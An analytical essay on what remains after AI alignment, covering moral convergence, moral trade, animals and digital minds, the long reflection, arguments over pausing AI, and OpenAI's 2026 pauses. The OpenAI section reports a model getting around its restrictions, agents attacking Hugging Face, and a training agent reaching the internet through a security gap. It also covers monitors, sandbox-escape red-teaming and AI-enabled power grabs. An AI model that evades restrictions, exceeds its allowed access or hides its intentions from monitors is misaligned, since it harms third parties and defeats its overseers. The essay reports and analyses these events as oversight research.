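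Past moral progress often depended on victims who could protest, strike and persuade. Chickens and people who do not exist yet can't do this, and engineers could design digital minds that never complained about mistreatment. So even if moral progress has been real, the process that produced it may not work on the moral questions that remain.

Superintelligent advisers would help people who disagree because they have the facts wrong, but only if those people wanted the advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it. A man buying his wife a birthday present would probably still buy it even if he suspected that, after a million years of reflection, he would give the money to strangers.

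Being much richer might make people more generous, since they would run out of things to buy for themselves. So far, there is little sign of this. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, this would earn them $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income.

The essay's main argument covers both the possibility that moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, and the possibility that it is false. If it is true, careful thinkers have something to converge on, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the truth to strike most people as very strange. If believing a moral claim necessarily motivates people, they may avoid learning claims that would require large sacrifices. If it doesn't, they may learn the truth and carry on as before, like someone who agrees that he ought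 to give to charity and doesn't.

If antirealism is true, there are no objective moral facts. "Good" might then mean whatever you would want after reflection, which is easier to care about. But for others to agree, they would have to reach the same values from different starting points and through different ways of reflecting. An antirealist who rejects objective correctness in morality cannot easily say that one way of reflecting is objectively correct.

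Even if everyone became a classical utilitarian, they would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what sizes and types of brain produce them most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse call these open choices "free parameters". People with other views would have more, including how to weigh happiness against other goods and how quickly additional amounts of each good decline in value. Reflection also has free parameters, such as how much to trust a strong intuition that conflicts with a simple theory.

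This is a good reason to doubt that antirealists would agree exactly. Whether that matters depends on how bad they would find each other's preferred worlds. If two utilitarians chose slightly different kinds of bliss, and each thought the other's was 95% as good, either could safely let the other run the universe. The disagreement would be ruinous only if each thought the other's choice was nearly worthless. The realist half of the argument is more speculative, since nobody knows how strange the moral truth would be.

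The argument is also a problem for people who trust humans but not AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is less likely that only humans would converge than that hardly anyone would, or that many humans, aliens and AI systems would. If the target is very narrow, shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to it. Something about the world would have to lead people there, perhaps very strong arguments or the nature of good experiences, and it might lead other minds there too.

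MacAskill and Moorhouse think you could do more good by assuming that many people would converge, and working to improve the future they would share, than by assuming that hardly anyone would and seizing as much power as possible. In their example of the second case, you have a billionth of all power, and the future is on course for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you had all the power. If you spent your life becoming a hundred times more powerful, you might raise this to a millionth.

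### Could people trade instead?

People who never agree might still make a deal. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's simplest example of moral trade, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so he starts recycling, she stops littering, and both think the world has improved.

Much larger deals may be possible in space. Most people might be content with a common-sense utopia, while a minority of total utilitarians might want as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the utilitarians every other galaxy within reach. If the utilitarians began with 1% of all resources, they could get only about 1% of what they wanted without a deal. With this deal, they would get all but about one part in 20 billion, and the majority would still have nearly everything it cared about. Superintelligent systems might make this easier by finding good bargains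 and making them impossible to break.

This possibility is much of why MacAskill has become more hopeful. When he wrote *What We Owe the Future*, he thought that if humanity survived, the expected value of the future was less than 1% of what it might be. He later revised this to nearly 10%, and after more analysis to between 5% and 10%. He calls it "a big caveat" that his estimate sets aside futures with suffering on an astronomical scale. The figure is his best guess rather than the output of a model.

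The deal over the galaxies works because one group needs very little. If both groups wanted as many galaxies as possible, each could gain only at the other's expense. This could become common once people have everything else they want, since some might begin collecting galaxies for their own sake. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in a thousand had altruistic preferences, such people would make up about one in a hundred of those whose desire for resources had no limit. Some pairs of groups might find a use for a galaxy that satisfied both, such as a society that was both blissful and wise. But two religions that wanted to fill it with worship of different gods would struggle to find one.

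Threats could also make bargaining disastrous. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources. Giving in would leave him with fewer resources for doing good, but if he refuses, she may do what he most wanted to prevent. On views that give suffering more weight than happiness, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value. People with the best values may also be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to people who make threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse have not studied threats closely, and note that researchers are reluctant to publish on them for fear of making them more likely.

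Trade also depends on enough people having power. If only a few do, it is less likely that one of them holds the right view and can bargain for it, and a dictator does not need to bargain with anyone. Even when power is widely shared, a majority could ban what a minority values most. MacAskill compares this to laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which someone who valued only pleasure might see as a ban on the best goods money can buy.

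It could help to make a deal early, before people are so rich that only more galaxies will satisfy them. But an early deal would settle who gets what before people have reflected much.

### What about those who cannot bargain?

The farmer's pigs have nothing to trade, and a system that followed the wishes of all living humans would give them no vote. Yudkowsky replies in Arbital that humans would protect animals if we would decide after reflection that they mattered. If we would not decide that, he thinks building their protection into the system would be a mistake. He adds that animals might have very odd wishes if a system extrapolated them, such as becoming emperors who rule over other, suffering animals.

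He admits that the builders could use both replies to exclude everyone but themselves. They could promise to include the rest of humanity if they decided after reflection that they should, and they might also worry about what other people would turn out to want. So he relies on a third reply, that animals can't support or obstruct the project, and that giving them votes would favour people who care about animals over people who don't. Those who care can use their own influence, and he expects this to be enough because few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide anything they wanted, so a small group that strongly objected should prevail.

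In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret asks us to imagine a system that followed only men's wishes. Nobody would think it acceptable to leave women out just because men might decide after reflection that women mattered equally, since they might not. He thinks the risk is greater for animals, since humans already treat them terribly for taste. It may be greater still for digital minds, which someone could easily copy in enormous numbers without being sure whether they were suffering.

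Moret would include every being with a reasonable chance of being able to feel. The system would give new beings a say only once they existed. If it could also count beings it was about to create, it might produce vast numbers of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes and then satisfy them. He admits that a squirrel's extrapolated wishes might be weird, and that predators might want to hunt. But he expects the wishes of potential victims to outweigh those of predators, because the desire to escape terrible suffering is so strong.

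Moret's comparison with women is hard to answer. If human reflection is as unpredictable as MacAskill and Moorhouse think, nobody can be confident that it would lead people to care about pigs. But a woman left out of the first system could say what she wanted, whereas a squirrel's extrapolated wishes would be as doubtful as those of Conitzer's ants. Builders could avoid this problem by giving weight to animals' welfare instead of their extrapolated wishes, though Yudkowsky would still object that they were imposing their own moral view.

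Yudkowsky's faith in a caring minority is more plausible than a prediction that everyone would come to care, since it requires only a few people to do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a minority could bargain for better treatment of digital minds if the improvements required little sacrifice from others. But the minority could fail if most people badly wanted to own such minds, and someone could exploit its concern by threatening to hurt the minds.

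Moret is unsure whether anyone should put his proposal into practice. A system designed to value digital minds might create huge numbers of them and fail to notice that they were suffering. If some of the people in charge strongly preferred a system that served only humans, a campaign to include animals might provoke a backlash that left animals worse off.

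## Can the remaining moral and political questions wait until after superintelligence?

People who cannot agree on whose values to use might hope to build an aligned superintelligence first, then use its help to settle ethics and politics. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets out the case for this before arguing against it. The case is that alignment is the only thing anyone needs to prepare for now. If the first superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over, and nobody will get to decide how to treat digital minds. If it is aligned, people can ask it how to treat them.

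### The long reflection

The version of this hope that allows the most time is the long reflection, an extended period in which humanity works out its values before making irreversible decisions. MacAskill described it in interviews in 2018. The introduction to one of them, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), gives the example of Immanuel Kant, an early supporter of universal democracy who also thought that women had no place in civil society. MacAskill's own example is Aristotle, who defended slavery despite being brilliant and morally serious. MacAskill thinks we are probably making mistakes as bad as these, and should find them before we spread them across the galaxy.

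*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's early remarks. He wanted humanity first to reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing, and then to keep as many options open as possible while perhaps 10 billion people spent 10,000 years debating what matters. In another interview, he suggested a million years. Ten thousand years would be a small part of a billion-year future, equivalent to about seven hours of an 80-year life, which is less time than most people spend choosing a career.

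People could begin without agreeing about ethics. MacAskill thinks more knowledge, more empathy and better cooperation would be good on almost any moral view. By the end, people might find a goal they could all support, or agree that part of civilization should pursue art and ordinary flourishing while another part pursued bliss.

He said it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He preferred AI systems that would offer arguments, and perhaps new experiences, while people made the judgements. If people did transfer decisions to AI, he thought they should do it gradually, perhaps over a very long time.

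A long reflection would be hard to start. EA Forum's *Long reflection* reports an objection from Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson that removing nearly all existential risk would itself take large, irreversible decisions about such things as world government and human enhancement, which are the decisions people were supposed to postpone. For example, making sure that nobody released an engineered virus for 10,000 years might require someone to watch every laboratory on Earth, and whoever did the watching could be very hard to remove. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker also asks whether humanity could keep such a period going once it had begun.

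Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes at length, argues instead that leaving moral questions to our wiser descendants works well if careful, compassionate people end up in charge, but that such futures would probably have gone fairly well anyway. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where something goes wrong unexpectedly and compassionate people never get control.

### Dickens's dilemma

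Dickens makes a similar point about superintelligence in *Pausing AI is the best answer to post-alignment problems*, published in April 2026. He argues that we can't leave the other problems until after superintelligence, even if researchers have solved alignment:

1. An aligned superintelligence either has locked-in values or is corrigible.
2. If its values are locked in, nobody can correct a moral mistake afterwards, so people have to answer the moral questions before they build it.
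3. If it is corrigible, people can take their time and reflect with its help. But the people in charge of it can also use it for other things.
4. If only a few people have access, the first of them could use it to take over the world. If many people have access, some of them will use it to do enormous harm.
5. So people must at least solve misuse and the concentration of power beforehand, and find a way to avoid lock-in that does not make either of them worse.

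Suppose the two ministers' country builds a corrigible system, and parliament votes for a century of reflection. The system will support that reflection only as long as the prime minister tells it to. If she is about to lose an election, she may tell it to keep her in power instead. Dickens expects something like this to happen by default, leaving a few company or government leaders with dictatorial control.

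The second step is a little too strong. A system that followed people's extrapolated wishes would have a fixed way of answering moral questions, but it would not need the answers in advance. Dickens says in a footnote that this approach, called coherent extrapolated volition, might be our best option if values have to be locked in, but that no AI developer is working on it. With such a system, people would not have to decide about the pigs beforehand, but they would still have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate and how, and they could not change that decision later.

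The danger in the fourth step may arrive even sooner than Dickens suggests. Forethought points out that people could use AI systems well short of superintelligence to seize a country or an AI company. This should be easier than a takeover by AI systems acting alone, because the people involved would already have some power. Nobody else could then use a later superintelligence to restore the balance, since the people who had seized power would control it.

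### A system that answers to many people

One commenter on Dickens's post called his choice between locked-in and corrigible values a false dichotomy. In the commenter's view, a superintelligence could refuse to help with power grabs or other awful things, but let people change its values through a legitimate process that required several parties to agree. Society could then correct its mistakes, and no small group could turn the system against everyone else. The commenter thought this might make a pause unnecessary, but favoured pausing or slowing down anyway.

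MacAskill takes a similar view in an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026. He describes a range of possible AIs. At one extreme is an AI like a hammer, which will hit a nail or a person's head equally well. At the other is an AI with goals entirely its own, which helps people only when it is paid or feels like it. Present systems fall in between because they refuse some requests. MacAskill would go further and give them some widely acceptable concern for others, without having them promote a particular moral view. He also thinks an AI would be less likely to be loyal to a single head of state if several countries wrote its constitution together.

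Dickens replied that a system which refuses to help with power grabs has at least one value locked in, and that nobody knows how to specify that value while leaving everything else open to change. He cited the researcher Max Harms, who argues that pure corrigibility is a safer target than any set of values because people could recover from the failures of a nearly corrigible system, whereas a system with nearly the right values might leave them permanently stuck in a bad or mediocre future.

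It is also hard to define a power grab. Forethought imagines an AI instructed to obey both the United States Constitution and the President. If the President gives an order that may be unconstitutional, it is unclear how sure the AI needs to be before it refuses. An AI that refuses too readily overrules an elected leader on its own judgement, but one that hardly ever refuses offers little protection against a power grab.

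The rule for changing the system's values raises the dilemma again on a smaller scale, because requiring more agreement makes the system harder to seize but easier to freeze. Suppose five democracies control it together, and each has an independent 20% chance (an invented figure) of becoming a dictatorship over the next few decades. If any three of them can change the system's values, there is about a 6% chance that dictators will be able to do so. If all five have to agree, that chance falls to 0.03%, but there is a 67% chance that at least one dictator will be able to block every change. The real risks would not be independent, since a dictator with some control over a superintelligence might use it to undermine the other democracies.

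Still, a 6% chance of capture is much better than handing the system to whoever reaches it first. Dickens is right that the rule would itself be locked in, but a flawed rule would not necessarily be as dangerous as flawed morals. Countries live with imperfect constitutions partly because they can amend them. His strongest objection is that nobody knows how to build such a system yet. Even if engineers did know, people would have to choose the five countries and agree on the rule before anyone switched the system on.

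### Who would win the struggle?

The commenter who wanted to get the right people into the room sees this as a very high-stakes political struggle, not a deep puzzle that philosophers need to solve first.

Dickens mostly accepts the reasoning, and concedes that becoming a good person and then acquiring absolute power would solve all the post-alignment problems at once. But he thinks there is "basically zero chance" that good people would beat power-hungry ones, and that it might even be impossible to seek absolute power and remain a good person. If power-hungry people won, he thinks the result could be better than extinction but still not good, or worse than extinction if they were vindictive enough to torture their enemies forever.

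MacAskill gives some evidence for this in the interview with Wiblin. Stalin, Hitler and Mao all had near-total power and terrifying personalities, and he thinks this is because the process of rising to the top of a dictatorship selects for such people. He also thinks absolute power would make even a decent person less likely to reflect well, because people improve their values largely by dealing with others who can disagree with them.

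"Basically zero" still seems too confident. Stalin rose by defeating rivals in a violent one-party state. A company founder or elected president who came to control a superintelligence would have needed ambition too, but would have gained power by a different route. Some past rulers have also given up power voluntarily. The historical record is a good reason to expect bad odds, but it is a poor basis for estimating them.

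The timing of the struggle also matters. Forethought argues that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could each promise that, if it reached superintelligence first, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country might well prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of having all of them. But once one country has won, it has no reason to sign. Similarly, nearly every American might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could take control, those people will work harder to prevent any restrictions.

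The other half of Dickens's fourth step is that spreading power widely is risky. If thousands of groups could use a superintelligence to design a biological weapon, one of them probably would. MacAskill therefore doesn't think it is crazy to want very few people in charge during the most dangerous years, though he disagrees. Forethought would like many people to have access to superintelligent advice but not to particularly dangerous knowledge. This could work if the system reliably refused to share that knowledge, but someone would still have to decide what it should refuse.

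### Would a superintelligence be any good at philosophy?

The hope of settling ethics later also depends on a superintelligence being a good adviser on ethics. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, doubts that it would be. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, he compares philosophy to the hands in AI-generated pictures. When he wrote, image generators could produce beautiful landscapes but often drew hands with six fingers or two thumbs, because few of the pictures they learned from showed hands clearly and hands can take many positions.

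Dai expected engineers to fix image generators' trouble with hands eventually, because anyone can spot a sixth finger and people can take more photographs. Generators did later get much better at hands. Philosophy also has a shortage of good examples, but nobody can produce more of them quickly, and people often can't tell whether an answer is right. So AI might advance much faster in science and persuasion than in working out what to do with the results. A superintelligence might also talk people into bad moral views that they don't know how to argue against.

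One commenter replied that people would notice if an AI was bad at philosophy and wouldn't give it power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that couldn't do mathematics. But if the farmer's system tells him that his pigs don't mind the sheds, he can't check that the way he could check a proof, and he would like to believe it. Dai also points out that a country can usually recover from a bad economic policy, but people might lock in their religious or political values to prove their loyalty and never be able to undo it.

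In the discussion of Dickens's post, Dai adds that this should worry people who think there are no moral facts. Even if nothing is objectively valuable, there may be right and wrong ways to turn emotions, vague moral intuitions and circular preferences into something a machine can pursue. For example, a system could get this wrong for the man with circular tastes in pizza toppings, even if no pizza is objectively best.

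Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, is more hopeful, and gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. Evolution did not select humans for philosophical ability, yet we seem to have acquired some along with the rest of our intelligence, and the same might happen to AI. Philosophy also needs few experiments, so it might progress quickly. Even if AI systems never found the right answers, Bentham's Bulldog thinks they would probably get closer than humans do.

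The essay describes two ways to help. In the first, philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning until the systems reason slightly better than the philosophers do. Those systems then grade the next ones, and so on. This works only if people can recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Dickens doubts that this ability extends far enough. In *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, he says that experts can tell that Kant is a better philosopher than an undergraduate, but asks whether they can tell if Kant is better than Hume.

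The second way comes from Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligences to reason by different rules, such as giving more weight to intuition or to simple theories. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then ask the one that did best about ethics. Philosophers would not have to grade a system far better at philosophy than they are. But rules that are good for predicting elections may be bad for judging whether a digital mind's life is worth living, and nobody could check the answer.

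Neither plan requires anyone to solve ethics before building superintelligence. Another commenter on Dai's post thought it would be enough to keep people from losing power, because AI systems could produce excellent philosophy later. This is reasonable if the people who keep power want excellent philosophy and will act on it. Dickens notes that factory farming continues even though nearly all moral philosophers agree it is wrong.

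### What a halt could change

Dickens concludes that people should stop building towards superintelligence until they know how to deal with these problems. A global halt would give people more time to work on all the problems at once, including alignment. He had already explained in *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (November 2025) why he did not expect research alone to be enough. Philosophers have made very little progress on some similar problems in 300 years, so he does not expect much in the next ten. Most research also addresses only one of the problems.

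His list has eight problems. If people had an independent 80% chance of solving each one in time, they would have only about a 17% chance of solving them all. If a halt raised each chance to 95%, the overall chance would be about 66%. The chances would not really be independent, though. Forethought expects success on one challenge to make success on others more likely, because better collective reasoning would help with many of them. This would make the chance of solving all eight without a halt higher than 17%. It also suggests that improving how people make decisions might help with many problems at once, as a halt might.

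A halt would help with these questions only if people used the time to work on them. Dickens says that AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment but mostly ignore the other problems, apart from what he calls a weak effort by Anthropic on issues like AI welfare. A commenter on his essay remarked that several companies and governments could afford to hire 10,000 philosophers and social scientists to work on these questions, but none has. That is a good reason not to trust the present course. But the same governments would be in charge during a halt, and they might neglect these questions even if it lasted twenty years.

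A halt would also be a poor substitute for the long reflection that MacAskill described. He imagined people with far greater intelligence and almost no risk of extinction. People during a halt would have roughly their present abilities and would still face the risk of nuclear war. They might make some progress on the moral questions, as people have before, but there is little reason to expect them to find answers good enough to lock in.

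A halt looks more likely to help with the political questions. A treaty can take years to negotiate, and people already know a good deal about dividing power, even if they do it badly. A halt would give governments time to decide who could change a superintelligence's values, and it would delay their finding out which of them was going to win. Researchers would also keep some influence. Forethought suggests that they could refuse as a group to work for companies or governments that crossed certain lines, but this threat will have very little force once AI can do their jobs.

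If nobody reached such agreements, a halt would mostly postpone the struggle. Fifteen years later, the second minister might find that a different prime minister was about to get the same corrigible system, with no new checks to stop her from misusing it. She might be better or worse than the first prime minister. The delay would still have some value for the people who lived through it, but it would not make a good outcome much more likely.

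Some people who accept most of this would rather delay the halt. One commenter on *Pausing AI is the best answer to post-alignment problems* would pause once AI can greatly speed up work on these problems, and would take particular care to avoid concentrating power. Another argued for pausing now, whether or not there is also a later pause. Waiting makes sense if the AI systems will be good at the work needed. If Dai is right, by then they may be excellent at programming and persuasion but still mediocre at philosophy. They could still help governments draft a treaty, but it would be risky to rely on them for answers about what people should want. Someone might also use them to seize power before the pause began.

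## What exactly is the objection "pause and do what?"

A halt would not be worthwhile if governments ignored these questions during it, and many people suspect they would. In 2024, MIRI published a communications strategy that called for shutting down development of the most advanced AI. One reader replied, "You want to shut down AI to give more time… for what?"

The reader suggested calling the missing activity X. People who want a shutdown want X to go faster than AI, so they should care about "the ratio between the speed of X and the speed of AI". They could raise that ratio by slowing AI down or speeding X up. The reader could not tell which would be more efficient, because the strategy did not seem to specify what X was or how easy it would be to speed up.

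Someone else in the discussion hoped that human enhancement would speed up work on alignment. The reader was glad to have a specific idea and immediately asked how anyone would do it. A second person thought people could gain a lot from clever uses of safe AI systems, even if language models never improved again. A third expected natural selection to make the most capable people more intelligent if humanity survived for a few centuries. These possible answers need very different amounts of time.

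Someone who works on gene editing and would welcome a pause worried that the world might get one when nobody had "any game plan for what to do with that time". A critic who prefers other rules argues that nearly all regulation slows AI, but that compulsory safety tests or a register of advanced chips would also be useful in themselves, while a pause alone would not. This is a fair objection to a pause alone, but it doesn't help much if tests and registers slow AI too little.

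### How fast does X have to be?

Suppose X needs W more years at its present pace, and superintelligence is T years away at its present pace. If people slow AI down by a factor s, superintelligence arrives in sT years. If they speed X up by a factor k, X takes W/k years. X finishes in time if W/k ≤ sT, or equivalently if

s × k ≥ W/T

If W is 20 years and T is 4 years (both figures are invented), then s × k has to be at least 5. People could slow AI to a fifth of its present speed, so that both would take 20 years, or make X five times as fast, so that both would take 4. They could also halve the speed of AI and make X two and a half times as fast, so that both would take 8.

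In this model, doubling the speed of X does as much good as halving the speed of AI, so the reader was right to ask which would be easier. If X is a small field with little money, doubling its speed may be much easier than making the world's richest companies work at half speed. But if X depends on waiting for very clever children to grow up, money won't speed it up much.

A pause is slightly different from a slowdown, because AI development stops completely and then continues as before. A pause of d years delays superintelligence until T + d years from now, so X finishes in time if W/k ≤ T + d. With a two-year pause, X has 6 years instead of 4. At its present pace, it would be 30% complete when superintelligence arrived, rather than 20%. To finish it, people would need a much longer pause, a much faster X, or some of both:

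| How many times faster people make X (k) | Years X then needs | Length of pause needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 16 years |
| 2 | 10 | 6 years |
| 3 | 6.7 | 2.7 years |
| 4 | 5 | 1 year |
| 5 | 4 | None |

A two-year pause therefore makes the difference only if people also make X go between about 3.3 and 5 times as fast. If X goes slower than that, it will not be finished in time even with the pause, and if it goes faster, it will be finished in time without one. The same pause would be far more useful if X needed 5 years at its present pace, because X would then finish a year early instead of a year late.

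A pause may also delay superintelligence by less time than the pause lasts. Computing power could accumulate during a halt and allow a sudden jump in capability afterwards, which people call a compute overhang. If superintelligence was four years away when a two-year pause began, but arrived three years after the pause ended, the pause would have delayed it by only one year. X might also slow down during a pause if the people working on it needed new AI models, as some alignment researchers may. But engineers with no new models to build might start working on X and speed it up.

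### What if X is only partly finished?

Nobody knows how long any of the proposed activities would take. It is therefore hard to promise that a given pause would be long enough, but a pause could still be worthwhile. Suppose one of these activities is equally likely to need any amount of time up to 40 years, and that four years are available without a pause. A two-year pause would then raise the chance of finishing in time from 10% to 15%, even though it would probably still be too short.

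The model also assumes that X is worth nothing until it is complete. Supporters of a halt can reply that partial progress may lower the risk too. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% with no progress on X and falls steadily to zero as X is completed. A two-year pause that takes the work from 20% to 30% done then lowers the chance from 40% to 35%, again a gain of five percentage points, although X still needs another 14 years of work. Many people would think that was worth a two-year delay.

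How good this reply is depends on what X is. A monitor that catches half of an AI system's attempts to escape is much better than no monitor. But if only half of the countries able to build superintelligence sign a treaty against it, the treaty may not prevent anything. Partial progress could increase the risk if researchers learned to make AI systems look safe before they learned to make them safe, since companies might then release them sooner.

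### Three different complaints

People who ask "pause and do what?" may mean that nobody has said what to do during the pause, that the proposed activity would not work, or that nobody has said when AI development could restart. A good answer to one may not satisfy someone who meant another.

If the objection is that nobody has named an activity for the pause, a supporter can name one. The answer is more convincing if it includes who would do the work, roughly how long they would need, and why they would not finish without a halt. Some supporters would rather not answer yet. *What happens after we stop AI* openly leaves the question until after the stop because it holds that everyone should have a say.

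Someone who thinks the work planned for a pause would fail needs evidence that it can succeed, because no pause is long enough for an impossible task. For example, one sceptic about human enhancement doubts that a person with an IQ of 200 could control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. Giving that person another ten years would not obviously help. Somebody replied that the person would not have to control the AI if they could design it to want the right things. For alignment research, a supporter might point to a method that had worked on several generations of models, each more capable than the last. This would not prove that the method would work on a superintelligence, but it would be a reason to give researchers more time.

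To answer the complaint about restarting, a supporter must describe a test for when development could resume and say who would apply it. This matters most to people who fear that a pause would become permanent. One of them notes that some past moratoriums ended quickly, such as biologists' voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974, while others became indefinite legal bans. This critic thinks an indefinite pause on AI would probably do more harm than good. The critic would presumably still object if everyone spent the pause doing useful research.

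Saying when to stop is often easier than saying when to restart. One proposal would have a developer pause when its model can do 80% of the tasks involved in copying itself to other computers, with 80% reliability, and continue only after showing that the resulting risks will not arise. Testers could measure whether a model had reached that threshold, but they might argue for years about whether the developer's evidence was sufficient.

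The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter listed plenty of work for laboratories and governments and set a minimum length for the pause, but gave no clear test for ending it. The institute's 2025 statement gives two conditions for lifting a ban on superintelligence, scientific consensus and public support, but names no activity that would bring about either.

### What OpenAI did with its pauses

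OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times in 2026 and could say fairly precisely what it did with the time. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a pause in employees' use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model had been getting around its restrictions. Researchers turned these failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that could interrupt it.

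OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be minor, so it restored limited access. It doesn't mention setting a standard for this decision before seeing the results.

OpenAI stopped more of its work in July and August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each research job to decide whether the job could safely resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results) on its latest models intended for release.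 It held back its largest planned training run for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

During this time, OpenAI's engineers isolated risky work from the internet and other systems, and extended their monitoring. If the monitors detect a likely serious breach, staff are now expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitors partly rely on the models' written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research has found such reasoning to be an unreliable guide to a model's aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew this and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

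A research job could resume once it met the new security requirements, which staff could check, but the largest run had to wait for "more evidence of alignment", a much vaguer condition. OpenAI also prioritized safety and alignment research when moving work to the more secure systems, which suggests that the pause had interrupted some of that research too. In the model's terms, OpenAI had slowed down part of X along with AI.

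The September pause had a clearer condition for ending. An agent in training had reached the public internet through a gap in OpenAI's restrictions. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the company said it would resume work on its most capable models only after verifying that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). It said it would not resume training the model involved.

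OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which engineers repaired. During the pause, OpenAI also published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument about risk, backed by evidence, like those engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on frontier models, but it treats full safety cases as a goal.

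OpenAI has ended this pause, and the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes it as saying that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI had an answer to all three complaints, because it had named the work, had good reason to think the work would help, and had said what would end the pause. But OpenAI itself judged whether it had met its condition for resuming. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the repairs.

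OpenAI was less clear about how long it would keep the new restrictions. It now trains its most advanced models without internet access and plans to continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI did not explain what those safeguards would be. By November, the company had made stopping part of its normal procedure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and again before its public release.

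### Why a few weeks at one company show little about a worldwide halt

These pauses were long enough because X was small. OpenAI needed to repair its security, and it could wait until its engineers had done so. If X needs 20 years, a two-week pause provides about 0.2% of the time. A permanent 1% slowdown would delay a superintelligence that was four years away by about two weeks. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, so the monitoring might slow the company more in the long run than the August pause did.

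A pause at one company also doesn't stop anyone else. When OpenAI described its August pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, though Anthropic paused some of its own work soon afterwards. Most supporters of a worldwide halt would not be surprised that one company's pause changed little. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary supporter keeps explaining that he wants America and China to stop together and does not think a pause by one side would work, but his opponent keeps replying that America cannot stop alone.

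A joint halt would require government enforcement, which OpenAI's 11-day delay did not. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of the 2023 debate on pausing, reports some agreement that governments would have to ban the most advanced models, perhaps those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, while allowing smaller ones. Officials would need to detect violations, and companies' incentive to break the ban would grow over the years. OpenAI could accept its short delay without losing many customers or much of its staff, but a company that could not train a better model for ten years might lose both.

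OpenAI could also restart as soon as its own managers were satisfied. Governments would have to agree that they had met the condition for ending a halt. Like the two ministers, they might disagree about what the condition was.

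## Could alignment research advance during a halt?

The first minister plans to lift the halt once alignment research has succeeded, but that research may require the more capable models that the treaty forbids. In that case, researchers could spend fifteen years studying models they already understand and learn little about the ones that worry them.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made this objection in the Effective Altruism Forum's debate of September 2023. She argued that nobody gets a complicated system right on the first try, so researchers have to watch a model misbehave, try a correction and see whether it works. A pause would have restricted them to GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought people could already align pretty well. Users could still trick GPT-4 into saying harmful things, but she pointed out that people can trick a loyal human assistant too.

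She also thought that alignment research is almost inseparable from capability research, meaning work that lets models do more. One of her examples was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people would rate highly. This was progress in alignment because it turned hard-to-control language models into helpful assistants, but it also made them much more useful. If most good alignment research is like this, a ban on capability research would also stop a lot of alignment research. Governments might also make researchers seek approval for each safety project, in case it made models more capable.

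Belrose expected a pause to bring back the conditions alignment researchers faced before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. They had nothing like a general intelligence to study then, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and occasionally ran toy experiments. She thinks they achieved very little and spread several misleading ideas that nobody had the evidence to refute.

### How well has the argument aged?

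Belrose was probably right that a pause in 2023 would have hidden some problems. GPT-4 could not work alone for long, so researchers limited to it would have had to guess at such problems instead of seeing OpenAI's long-running model get around its restrictions or OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face.

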